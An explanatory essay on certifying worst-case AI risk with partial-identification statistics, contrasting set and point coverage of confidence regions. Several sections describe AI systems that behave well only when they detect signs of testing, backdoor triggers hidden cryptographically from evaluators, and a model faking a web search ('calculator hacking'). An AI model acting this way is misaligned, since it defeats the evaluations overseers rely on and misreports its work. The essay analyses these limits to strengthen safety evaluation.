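# Set and point confidence regions for certifying worst-case AI risk

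## What does a worst-case risk certificate claim, and what do evaluations leave open?

A risk certificate for an AI system is an upper bound, r, on the harm the system does in use. Before release, developers run the system on prompts and tasks and grade the output. The bound is computed from those grades and holds with a stated probability, commonly 95%. Most of the theory behind such bounds comes from econometrics. Since around 1990, econometricians have systematically studied what is now called partial identification, where data can confine a quantity to a range but not fix a single value. A confidence region for such a quantity can cover either the whole range or each value in it taken singly, and a developer who wants to certify a worst case has to know which kind it is using.

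*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate of this sort for regulators. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then samples inputs from that range and computes an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system passes only if the bound does not exceed the authority's figure. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the range, which matters a good deal because users do not keep to the certified range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between how systems perform in pre-release evaluations and in the real world, and notes that such testing cannot anticipate every future failure.

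### Sampling error and missing identification

A developer who has finished testing is uncertain for two reasons, and more tests help with only one of them.

Sampling error comes from the finite number of tests. If 2% of sampled episodes turn out harmful (an episode is one conversation, or one task from start to finish), the rate in the population they were drawn from is probably near 2% but need not equal it. The discrepancy shrinks as the sample grows. Missing identification is uncertainty that would remain even with an infinite sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a survey in which some people do not answer. A larger survey brings in more non-answers as well as more answers, so a researcher who does not know why people stay silent cannot learn the population average from a survey of any size. Better data might solve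 the problem.

Manski traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed to reason from "hypothetical knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations". This means assuming we know everything that endless observation could teach, then asking what remains unknown. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, first works out what the full distribution would imply and only then what error a finite sample adds. An AI developer can do the same by imagining that the test suite runs forever. Some facts about deployment would still be missing, for instance because the tests cannot reproduce certain conditions of use.

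OpenAI's practice shows both kinds of uncertainty at a realistic scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased system write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and for one release they also audited roughly 700,000 sampled items of live traffic. They calculated that this audit would catch any new kind of misalignment that occurred in more than about 0.003% of the traffic, assuming that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. OpenAI's plainer account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the limit of the replay method at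 behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Both are sampling limits, so a larger sample would lower them.

The ChatGPT data, however, excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as most representative of the filtered traffic. Another million conversations from that traffic would make the estimates for it more precise, but would give the developer no new information about enterprise customers.

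### Terms and notation

A **configuration** *a* is a version of the system, together with its safeguards and terms of use, that a developer chooses to release. A **deployment model** θ is a full probabilistic description of how tested conditions, untested deployment conditions and harm are related. (Here "model" means a description of the world, not the AI system.) The **risk** R(a, θ) is the probability or expected size of harm from configuration *a* if θ is the true description.

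This definition of risk is close to established usage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that safety work traditionally defines risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. It also distinguishes the risk before mitigations from the residual risk after them. R(a, θ) is a residual risk because *a* includes the safeguards. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise recommends expected harm as the basic quantity for setting limits.

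The **identified set**, Θ_I, contains every deployment model that would still fit the evaluation results if testing were unlimited. Henry and Onatski (2012), in *Set Coverage and Robust Policy*, state this formally for a state of the world with two components, X and ε. Repeated experiments show how often each value of X occurs, and they never show ε. Each θ assigns a probability to every combination of the two. To test whether θ belongs to the identified set, one adds up its probabilities over all values of ε and compares the totals with the true frequencies of X:

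Θ_I = { θ : Σ_j P_θ(x_i, ε_j) = P_X(x_i) for every i }

Models that pass may disagree about ε as much as they like. If more than one passes, there is partial identification.

A **confidence region** is a set computed from a sample by a rule that ensures the set contains its target with probability at least 1−α. This probability is taken over repeated samples, which change the region but not the target. The **error probability** α is the maximum allowed probability that the region misses the target.

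### The basic bound

Suppose evaluation can reproduce a known share *p* of deployment episodes. Call the harm rate in that part μ and the harm rate in the rest λ. The overall probability of harm is the weighted sum

R = pμ + (1−p)λ.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) writes deployment risk in the same form, as a weighted sum over two conditions. With enough tests the developer learns μ. It learns nothing about λ, except that λ is a rate and so lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

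pμ ≤ R ≤ pμ + (1−p).

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) gives this interval for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 when some of the data are missing and nothing is known about the missing part. Its width is 1−p, the unobserved share, however many tests are run. Better analysis of the same data can't narrow it either, because every value in the interval corresponds to some possible λ.

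Suppose evaluation can reproduce 95% of a system's deployment episodes. The developer samples 1,900 of the episodes it can reproduce and finds that 38 are harmful, a rate of 2%. These 1,900 episodes correspond to a deployment of 2,000, including 100 that evaluation cannot reproduce. If all 100 are harmless, 38 of the 2,000 episodes are harmful, which gives the lower end of the interval, 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%. If all 100 are harmful, the total is 138, which gives the upper end, 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%.

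A deployment model in this example consists of four probabilities that add up to one, for four kinds of episode: reachable and harmful, reachable and harmless, unreachable and harmful, and unreachable and harmless. If the true rate of harm among reachable episodes is 2%, unlimited testing would fix the first two probabilities at 1.9% and 93.1%. The last two add up to 5%, and the identified set contains every way of dividing that 5% between them. Sampling error is small by comparison, since the standard error of the 2% estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. Running a hundred times as many episodes would reduce it to 0.03 but leave the five-point width unchanged.

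Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the developer assumes that harm is as common in the untested part as in the tested part, the interval narrows to a single value, 2%. Survey researchers make the same kind of assumption when they treat missing answers as missing at random, and Manski regards it as rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. If the developer can argue that no more than one untested episode in ten is harmful, the upper end drops from 6.9% to 2.4%. Both assumptions are subject to what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

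The bound also assumes that the reachable share *p* is known and that harm has a ceiling. Imbens and Manski extend their method to a share that the researcher has to estimate, but a developer with a new product may have only a guess. The cautious course is then to use the lowest plausible value. If that is 90%, the upper end rises from 6.9% to 11.8%. The ceiling for a probability is 1. For an expected size of harm, someone has to name a largest possible loss M, and the upper end becomes pμ + (1−p)M, where μ is now the average harm per tested episode. Without such a ceiling there is no upper bound, as Manski points out for medical and policy outcomes.

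### A clean test record

The effect is starkest when the tests find nothing. Suppose a system goes through 3,000 tests without a failure. The observed rate is zero, but a system with a small failure rate could easily produce a clean record by luck. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives the exact bound. One looks for the failure rate *q* at which a clean record would have a probability of just 5%. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1−q)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

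q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 the result is 0.0998%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 0.1%. Both calculations assume that the tests are independent draws from the reachable part of deployment.

Suppose testing cannot reach 2% of deployment. The upper bound on overall risk is then 0.98 × 0.0998% + 2%, or about 2.1%. This bound keeps its 95% confidence level because it counts the entire unreachable 2% as risk, so it is correct whenever the bound on the tested part is correct.

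| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound, tested part | 95% upper bound overall, 2% unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

The first 3,000 tests are useful, but the next 297,000 lower the overall bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who wants to certify a risk below 1% must either extend the tests to more of deployment or defend an assumption about the part they can't reach. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system and a much stricter target, an aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, meeting that standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. The share of driving that the tests can't reach would also have to be below one in a billion, unless the developer could defend an assumption about how the brakes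 behave there.

Another option is to certify only the reachable conditions. Then p = 1 by definition, and the 0.1% stands. This claim is legitimate as long as everyone reads the restriction, but the public will still use the system in the excluded 2% of cases. Manski complains that economists who cannot answer the question that matters for policy substitute a related one that their data can answer, and the same complaint applies here.

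Scholz warns that the two probabilities concern different things. The 2.1% refers to future episodes, and the 5% is the chance that the sample behind the bound was misleading. A developer can make α smaller, but this raises r.

### Two readings of "the risk is at most r"

The sentence "the risk is at most r" leaves open which risk the developer means. It could be the risk under the true deployment model, which makes the sentence an **actual-risk claim**. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) defines this kind of guarantee. In that paper, a certificate is an upper bound on the loss from a recommended action that holds with probability at least 1−α over repeated draws of the data, whichever possible value of θ is true. The data need not identify θ. A reader who sees a low bound can conclude that either the loss is low or something improbable has happened.

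The other possibility is a **worst-case claim**, which concerns the largest risk under any deployment model in the identified set. Henry and Onatski write this quantity in terms of benefit, so their decision maker values each action by its lowest benefit over the identified set. For harm, the equivalent is the maximum of R(a, θ) over all θ in Θ_I. If the developer's assumptions are right, Θ_I contains the true deployment model, so a bound on the worst case also bounds the actual risk, but a bound on the actual risk may not bound the worst case.

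In the example with 38 harmful episodes, suppose that the system causes harm in 4% of episodes in the untested twentieth of deployment. The actual risk is then 1.9% + 0.2% = 2.1%, while the worst case over the identified set is still 6.9%. If the developer had published a bound of 5%, it would have been correct for the actual risk but not for the worst case. The developer could not have learned from the evaluation that the actual risk was below 5%, because a system that caused harm in every untested episode could have produced the same 38 failures in 1,900 episodes.

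## Why do evaluations narrow deployment behaviour only to a set of models?

The example with 38 harmful episodes made two assumptions that favour the developer. It assumed that the tested kinds of episode turn out the same way in deployment as in testing, and that all 1,900 labels were correct. If either assumption fails, the identified set grows, and the untested 5% no longer limits its width.

Researchers argued this point informally before anyone proved it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that evaluations can set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a better way of using the system may bring out abilities the evaluators missed. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark.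 After Project Naptime gave it better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around the system, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart thought misalignment was even harder to rule out. A test can catch a system misbehaving, but a system might behave well only because it recognised the test. Formal results from 2026 give the conditions under which this kind of ambiguity arises.

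### When the system's behaviour depends on signs of a test

An **evaluation regime** is the procedure that produces the evidence, including the prompts, tools, instructions and scoring. It yields a limited set of interaction histories because evaluators can run only a limited number of conversations. Let Z be any feature of the system's input that is more common in the regime than in deployment, such as exam-like formatting or a standard safety instruction. The system's output may depend on Z. A statistical association learned in training is enough to cause this, even if the system does not understand that it is being tested.

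Under one description of a system, it refuses dangerous requests everywhere. Under another, it refuses them only when Z is present. If Z is present in every test, the two descriptions give the same probability to each reply in each test. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the descriptions also agree on every transcript and every possible set of results. No statistical procedure applied to those results can beat a coin toss at picking the right description. All the descriptions that match in this way form the **indistinguishability set**, which is the identified set of an evaluator who sees only behaviour, and only under one regime.

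The general theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator observes a limited set of histories, the range of possible systems includes some that react to Z, and at least two candidates agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. The proof takes only a few lines given the last assumption, and a sceptic could fairly object that this assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Because the theorem depends on it, the result is not a universal impossibility result. If a developer could show that its system was too simple to react to Z, or that something in its training ruled this out, the set of candidates consistent with the tests might shrink to a single member. Simplicity is not a promising argument for large language models, because researchers have fine-tuned even a small one to follow opposite rules depending on whether its instructions announce an evaluation. This shows that such systems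 can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Testing is useful because it eliminates every candidate model that would have misbehaved in the tests. More tests of the same kind cannot separate the remaining candidates, although a different kind of test might. This limit does not imply that a system which passes its tests is deceptive.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between signs of testing in the task and signs in the environment. If a system is given the same tasks in testing and deployment, a task that looks like a test will look like one in both settings, so the evaluation is still a reasonable guide to deployment behaviour. It is a less reliable guide when the signs come from features that differ between the two settings, such as an artificial file system.

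### When harmful inputs are rare in tests

In the example above, Z was present in every test, so the evaluator never saw the other behaviour. Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* covers the intermediate case, in which the inputs that set off harm, here called triggers, occur in tests but rarely. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. They can be ordinary inputs. One of Srivastava's examples is snow, which is rare in a self-driving car's test data but which an owner in a snowy region encounters on nearly every trip.

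The proof compares two systems. One is safe. The other gives the same outputs as the safe one except on triggers, where its expected harm is higher by L, so the deployment risks of the two differ by at least δL. An evaluator draws *m* test inputs independently. With probability (1−ε)^m none of them is a trigger, and then the two systems leave identical records. Suppose that either system was equally likely to be the one under test. Whatever risk the evaluator reports, it has a one-half chance of lying on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true risks, and a report on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap. Multiplying these together gives

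average error ≥ ½ × ½ × δL × (1−ε)^m = (δL/4)(1−ε)^m.

Whatever method the evaluator uses, its error averaged over repeated test samples is at least this large for one of the two systems.

Suppose that triggers are one in 100,000 test inputs (ε = 0.00001) but one in 20 deployment inputs (δ = 0.05). The unsafe system always causes harm on a trigger, and neither system causes harm in any other case (L = 1). The chance of seeing no trigger in 10,000 tests is about 90.5%, so the bound is 0.0125 × 0.905, or about 1.1 percentage points. This is conservative, because any single estimate has errors for the two systems that add up to at least δL, and a tighter version of the argument doubles the bound to 2.3 points.

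Nearly all of this comes from the assumed gap between ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.05, a factor of 5,000. If the evaluator drew tests from deployment, ε would equal δ, and 10,000 tests would include about 500 triggers. Without a gap, no trigger frequency can raise the bound for 10,000 tests above about a thousandth of a percentage point, because triggers rare enough to be missed in the tests would also be rare in deployment and so do little harm.

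Srivastava's theorem about adaptive evaluators, who choose each input based on earlier answers, confirms how much the bound depends on the gap. Srivastava places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. But deployment inputs then also hit triggers at an average rate of ε, and the bound falls to (εL/4)(1−mε). With the numbers above, that is about 0.0002 percentage points, roughly 5,000 times smaller than before.

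A large gap can remain after adaptive testing if cryptography protects the triggers. In Srivastava's construction, whoever controls the deployment inputs holds a secret key for producing triggers, and an evaluator with realistic computing power cannot find them without the key. This plausibly describes an attacker who has planted a backdoor, but it is much harder to see how an ordinary training run would produce both cryptographically protected triggers and someone in deployment who holds the key.

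As long as ε is above zero, more tests help evaluators who sample at random. The table keeps δ = 0.05 and L = 1.

| Tests | Lower bound on average error, ε = 0.00001 | Lower bound on average error, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.13 points | 1.25 points |
| 100,000 | 0.46 points | 1.25 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 points | 1.25 points |

If each test has a probability ε of 0.00001 of containing a trigger, the bound reflects sampling error, and about 300,000 tests give a 95% chance of encountering at least one trigger. If ε is zero, the tests cannot identify how the model behaves on triggers, so running more of them never tightens the bound.

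The middle column, however, makes testing look more informative than it is. In the two-system problem, an evaluator who finds a trigger knows that the system is the unsafe one, and so knows its deployment risk. A real evaluator who found three harmful replies in 300,000 tests would know that triggers exist, but not whether they make up one in 100,000 deployment inputs or one in 20. That frequency depends on the users, and tests from a different source cannot reveal it. The identified set can therefore remain wide even when ε is above zero and testing is unlimited.

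Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained systems have hidden triggers. This does little to weaken a worst-case claim, which has to hold for every deployment model consistent with the evidence, but it is a serious objection to using the bounds to judge how likely the bad case is.

### When software grades the results

Both arguments assume that the evaluator can see which episodes were harmful. At this scale, another language model usually makes that judgement. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 to grade the replies in their replay of ChatGPT traffic. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without further assumptions, such labels provide no information about the true rate of harmful episodes.

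A grader has a **sensitivity** *s*, the share of harmful episodes that it flags, and a **specificity** *c*, the share of harmless episodes that it passes. If μ is the true harm rate among tested episodes, then

share flagged = μs + (1−μ)(1−c).

The evaluator observes only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose that the grader flags 2% of episodes. Perhaps it flags 2% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, so its flags are unrelated to harm. The equation then holds for every μ from 0 to 1. The identified set for the harm rate therefore runs from 0 to 1 even in the part of deployment that the developer has tested, however many episodes the developer runs.

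Adding graders does not by itself narrow the set. Several graders, or one that answers repeatedly, give the evaluator a pattern of votes for each episode, but any pattern could be just as common among harmless episodes as among harmful ones. Statisticians have traditionally avoided this problem by assuming that raters make their mistakes independently within each group of episodes, harmful or harmless, so that agreement between them is evidence. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption for language models, which share training data and methods and may therefore make the same mistakes. A weaker assumption, that harmful episodes attract at least as many flags as harmless ones, also leaves the set at 0 to 1, because both kinds could attract the same number.

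The result also applies to confidence regions. If nothing restricts the grader's errors, any interval that covers the true rate with probability at least 1−α must be the whole interval from 0 to 1 with probability at least 1−2α. At the 95% level, a valid interval is therefore uninformative in at least 90% of samples.

Few evaluators would believe that their grader is pure noise, but their reason for trusting it has to come from outside the grades. Usually it comes from calibration, in which people label a sample of episodes by hand and compare their labels with the grader's. Suppose this establishes that the sensitivity is at least *a* and the specificity at least *b*. Writing *w* for the share of episodes flagged, Chen and colleagues prove that

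(w + b − 1)/b ≤ μ ≤ w/a,

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. The upper end follows because the flagged episodes include at least a share *a* of the harmful ones. If the grader flags 2%, and if *a* is 80% and *b* is 99%, the true rate is between 1.0% and 2.5%.

A grader that misses most harm makes the bound much looser. If the grader's sensitivity *a* is only 20%, the upper end rises to 10%, and a clean record over 3,000 tests supports a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader with roughly that sensitivity checking agents that handle transactions. In one case the grader flagged nothing, so a correction that rescales the number of flags would still give zero.

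Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 expert-labelled items, 65% of which were toxic. The graders were older systems. GPT-4, the most accurate of them, flagged 56.2% of the items. The lower confidence limits for its sensitivity and specificity were 75.5% and 82.3%, which put the true share of toxic items between 46.8% and 74.4%. That interval contains the correct figure of 65% but is 28 points wide. If the evaluator had recorded only how many graders voted "toxic", and not which ones, the interval would have been 48 points wide.

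### What shrinks the identified set

Calibrated labels are useful only if the grader makes errors on new episodes at the rates it did on the labelled ones. When *s* and *c* are known exactly, the equation for the share flagged has a single solution,

μ = (w + c − 1)/(s + c − 1),

which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for correcting reported scores. The denominator, *J*, measures the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for pure noise.

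*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators calibrate a grader on one system's answers and reuse that calibration for another's. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Such a mismatch distorts the corrected estimate in proportion to 1/*J*, so the distortion is greatest when the grader is poor. In one comparison, the correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the worse system was better. A developer who calibrates a safety grader on one release and applies it to the next also assumes that the grader performs the same on both, and can check this only by labelling some of the new release's output.

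Sampling from real deployment deals with the gap between ε and δ. The replay method of Williams and colleagues does this, but its forecasts hold only if future traffic resembles past traffic and the replay environment behaves like the live one. Their largest errors came mainly from the environment. In "calculator hacking", a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They also caution that their results do not show robustness to a step change in capabilities. This is a considerable restriction, because new capabilities are a common reason for releasing a new model.

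A developer with no access to current traffic can reweight old tests to match the expected mix of users. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) states that identification in this situation requires test data containing every kind of case that occurs in deployment, and a record of whatever affects both a case's outcome and its chance of receiving a label.

Reweighting corrects only for a change in the mix of inputs. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), the precision of a classifier that could decline to answer fell to 75% when out-of-scope requests increased. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 94%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting could not help when the same inputs began to lead to different outcomes, because the inputs looked the same as before and only new labels can reveal such a change.

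A developer may argue instead that its tests differ only slightly from deployment. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance τ, the most that any event's probability differs between the two settings. Srivastava notes that if the input distributions are within τ of each other, risk measured on one is off by at most τL for the other. If an input is equally likely to come from a test or from deployment, the best possible detector will identify its source correctly with probability (1+τ)/2. To guarantee that risk differs by no more than one percentage point when L = 1, the developer would have to show that even the best detector is right at most 50.5% of the time.

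It is hard to establish that no detector can reliably tell tests from real traffic, since one that fails may just be a bad detector. The claim is much easier to refute. Williams and colleagues found that a detector could tell traditional tests from real traffic almost without error, so for those tests τ is close to 1 and the limit excludes almost nothing.

Evidence from inside the system can distinguish two candidates that behave identically in tests if their internal computations differ. A probe, here, is a classifier that reads the system's internal activations to detect whether a trigger is active. Srivastava corrects the probe's output with the same formula that evaluators use for graders, where *w* is now the share of deployment inputs on which the probe fires. The evaluator therefore needs a sample of deployment inputs as well as a probe.

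Estimating how many deployment inputs are triggers also requires knowing the probe's accuracy very precisely. Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 90% fires on 6% of deployment inputs. If its specificity is 95%, triggers make up 1.2% of all deployment inputs. The estimate falls to zero if the specificity is 94% and rises to 2.3% if it is 96%. To measure accuracy this precisely, researchers need systems whose triggers they already know, most likely because they planted them. They then have to assume that the probe works equally well on triggers that nobody planted.

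## How does covering the whole set differ from covering each point in it?

Better evidence can shrink the identified set, but a developer still has to estimate the set from a finite number of tests. In the example with 38 harmful episodes, the estimated interval runs from 1.9% to 6.9%, and a confidence region adds a margin at each end to allow for sampling error. The size of the margin depends on whether the region has to contain the entire interval or only the true risk, which is a single value within it.

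### The two definitions

Let C_n be a region computed from *n* tests. It has **set coverage** if

P(Θ_I ⊆ C_n) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 5%, this means that in at least 95% of repeated evaluations the region contains every member of the identified set at once. The region has **point coverage** if

P(θ ∈ C_n) ≥ 1 − α for every θ in Θ_I.

Point coverage is how often the region contains a member of the identified set that was chosen before the data came in. The region may miss different members in different evaluations. Set coverage and point coverage can also be defined for a single number such as the risk R, whose identified set is an interval.

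Set coverage implies point coverage, and the proof is short. Choose any θ in Θ_I. Whenever C_n contains the whole of Θ_I it also contains θ, so

P(θ ∈ C_n) ≥ P(Θ_I ⊆ C_n) ≥ 1 − α.

Imbens and Manski prove this for intervals in the first lemma of their paper, but the argument works for sets of any shape.

A region that covers each point 95% of the time may cover the whole set less often. Suppose the identified set has 20 members and every evaluation produces a region that leaves out exactly one, with each member left out equally often. Each member then lies in the region 95% of the time, yet the region never contains the whole set. For intervals, the shortfall is limited, because an interval that contains both ends of the identified set also contains everything between them. If it misses each end at most 5% of the time, it misses at least one of them at most 10% of the time. A 95% point interval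 therefore covers the whole identified interval at least 90% of the time.

In simulations in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), regions designed to cover a single value covered the whole set less often than their stated level. The shortfall was larger for a standard method that is valid only for fully identified quantities. When the quantity was close to being identified, that method's 90% regions covered the whole set only about 66% of the time.

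### From whole intervals to single values

As Imbens and Manski recount, Manski and three colleagues computed separate confidence intervals for the lower and upper bounds of the identified interval in 1992. In papers of 1998 and 2000, Horowitz and Manski then worked out how far to widen the estimated interval at both ends so that it covers the entire identified interval with a chosen probability.

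*Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007) then extended set coverage from intervals to sets of almost any shape. Although it was published after Imbens and Manski's 2004 paper, its first version dates from May 2002, and Imbens and Manski cite the work as part of the approach they depart from.

Chernozhukov and colleagues begin with a criterion function Q(θ), which is zero for every member of the identified set and positive everywhere else. For an interval, Q(r) can be the squared distance from *r* to the nearest point of the interval. They estimate Q from the data as Q_n, and the region consists of all values at which nQ_n is at most a cutoff *c*. This region contains the entire identified set exactly when the largest value of nQ_n over that set is at most *c*, so the cutoff for set coverage is the 95th percentile of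 that largest value. If no formula gives the percentile, one can estimate it by recomputing the criterion on many small subsamples of the data. Point coverage needs only the 95th percentile of nQ_n at a single value, and this cutoff is usually smaller.

Imbens and Manski shifted the goal from covering the whole set to covering each point in it. In Molinari's summary, they argued that there is often one true value behind the data even when the data cannot identify it, so a researcher may reasonably want to cover only that value. Most later work followed them. Molinari cautions that some problems have no single true value, for instance when survey respondents state their beliefs about the future as ranges, and then only set coverage makes sense. Molinari also cites Henry and Onatski's objection that point coverage can mislead someone who chooses by the worst case.

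### Why a single value needs a smaller margin

In the running example, the developer estimates a harm rate of 2% in the tested part of deployment. At that rate, a single outcome, harmful or harmless, has a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. Dividing by √1,900 gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points for the estimated rate. Each end of the interval includes the estimated rate multiplied by 0.95, so each end has a standard error of about 0.31 points. Both ends depend on the same estimate, so they move up or down together.

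A region for the whole set can fail in two ways. If the sample happens to contain too many harmful episodes, the region's lower end may rise above the true lower bound. If it contains too few, the upper end may fall below the true upper bound. To keep the total failure rate at 5%, the developer allows 2.5% for each. This requires a margin of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.6 points, so the set region runs from about 1.3% to 7.5%.

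Now suppose the developer only wants to cover the true risk, and that the true risk is 6.9%, at the upper end. Too few harmful episodes in the sample could push the region's upper end below 6.9%. Too many could cause a miss only by raising the region's lower end above 6.9%, which would take an error of about 18 standard errors and is practically impossible. The developer can therefore allot the whole 5% chance of a miss to one side, which reduces the margin to 1.645 standard errors, or 0.5 points. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the true risk is at the lower end. Because the developer does not know which end matters, it uses 1.645 at both, and the point region runs from about 1.4% to 7.4%.

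Imbens and Manski's method uses the fact that when the interval is wide, the true value can be near only one of its ends. The point region covers values further inside the interval more often than values at the ends. If the actual risk is 2.1%, as it would be if 4% of untested episodes were harmful, the point region covers it about 98.9% of the time.

The upper end differs by only a tenth of a percentage point between the two regions, and this difference disappears with more data.

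| Episodes sampled from the tested part | 95% set region | 95% point region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 1.30% to 7.50% | 1.40% to 7.40% |
| 190,000 | 1.84% to 6.96% | 1.85% to 6.95% |
| Unlimited | 1.90% to 6.90% | 1.90% to 6.90% |

Five of the confidence region's roughly six percentage points of width come from the untested episodes. Molinari recommends reporting an estimate of the identified set alongside the confidence region, so that readers can see how much of the width is sampling error. This developer would report an estimated set of 1.9% to 6.9% and a confidence region of 1.3% to 7.5%.

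These margins rest on the normal approximation to sampling error. The approximation is adequate with 38 harmful episodes, where exact binomial limits would raise the ends of the set region by at most 0.1 percentage points. It fails when tests find no harmful episodes, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero and the formula adds no margin, however few tests the developer has run. Imbens and Manski exclude this case by assuming that the variance stays above some positive number. A developer in this position has to use an exact bound instead, such as 0.0998% for 3,000 tests with no harmful episodes.

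Bayesian intervals fail differently. Suppose a developer regards every harm rate from 0 to 1 in the untested part as equally likely. With unlimited tests, its central 95% interval for the risk would run from about 2.0% to 6.8%. That interval lies strictly inside the identified set, so it always misses the true risk if the risk is at either end of the set. Molinari reports a general result by Moon and Schorfheide that Bayesian intervals for a partially identified value end up too narrow to have point coverage. Bayesian regions for the whole set can do better. The researcher puts a prior only on what the data can reveal, here the harm rate in the tested part, and then works out the interval that each possible rate implies.

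### When the untested part is very small

The one-sided argument depends on the interval being wide compared with sampling error. Suppose evaluation can reproduce 99.9% of deployment, and the developer samples 2,000 deployment episodes, about two of which evaluation can't reproduce. The harm rate in the tested part is again 2%. The identified interval is now 0.1 percentage points wide, while the standard error is still 0.31 points. The true risk is close to both ends of the interval, so errors in both directions matter again.

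With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, the region now covers a true risk at either end only 92.5% of the time. It is also too narrow, at 1.13 points wide, compared with 1.23 points for the ordinary 95% interval of a developer who could test everything. Losing access to a thousandth of deployment should not make the developer's estimate more precise.

Imbens and Manski remove the anomaly by letting the critical value depend on the width of the interval. Let G be that width in standard errors, and let C be the critical value. If the true risk is at the upper end, the region misses it when the estimate is more than C standard errors too low, or more than C + G too high. The probability of neither happening is

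Φ(C + G) − Φ(−C),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the expression is the same for the lower end. Values in between have higher coverage, so it is enough to get the ends right. The developer therefore solves

Φ(C + G) − Φ(−C) = 1 − α, with G = √N (1−p) / (σ√p).

N counts all sampled deployment episodes, including those that evaluation cannot reproduce, and σ is the standard deviation of 0.14. (Imbens and Manski write α for the coverage level, so their right-hand side is simply α.)

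For p = 0.999 and N = 2,000, G is 0.001 × 44.72 / (0.14 × 0.9995), or about 0.32. The equation is then Φ(C + 0.32) − Φ(−C) = 0.95. Trying C = 1.82 gives 94.9% and C = 1.83 gives 95.1%, so C is about 1.825. The corrected region is 1.24 points wide, which is slightly wider than the 1.23 points for the developer who can test everything, as expected.

| Share evaluation can reproduce | Width of identified interval, in standard errors | Coverage with 1.645 | Corrected critical value |
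|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.4 | 95.0% | 1.645 |
| 99.5% | 1.60 | 94.9% | 1.65 |
| 99.9% | 0.32 | 92.5% | 1.825 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 90.3% | 1.94 |
| 100% | 0 | 90.0% | 1.96 |

The correction matters little unless the gap is smaller than about two standard errors. An AI developer whose tests miss several per cent of deployment can ignore it. It becomes relevant for narrow products with almost complete test coverage, or when a strong assumption has shrunk the interval.

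Larger samples seem to solve the problem, since G grows with √N. With 200,000 episodes, the 99.9% row would have a G of 3.2, and 1.645 would be fine. For any fixed share below 100%, the coverage of the simple region does approach 95% as the sample grows. But for any fixed sample size, there is some share close enough to 100% for which coverage is barely above 90%. Econometricians therefore ask for **uniform** coverage, which means that one sample size must be large enough for all the situations under consideration:

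lim inf (N → ∞) inf over P, inf over θ in Θ_I(P), of P(θ ∈ C_N) ≥ 1 − α.

The two infima select the worst data-generating process P and the worst member of its identified set before N goes to infinity. A developer has one finite sample and does not know which process produced it, so the uniform version is the one that supports a practical guarantee.

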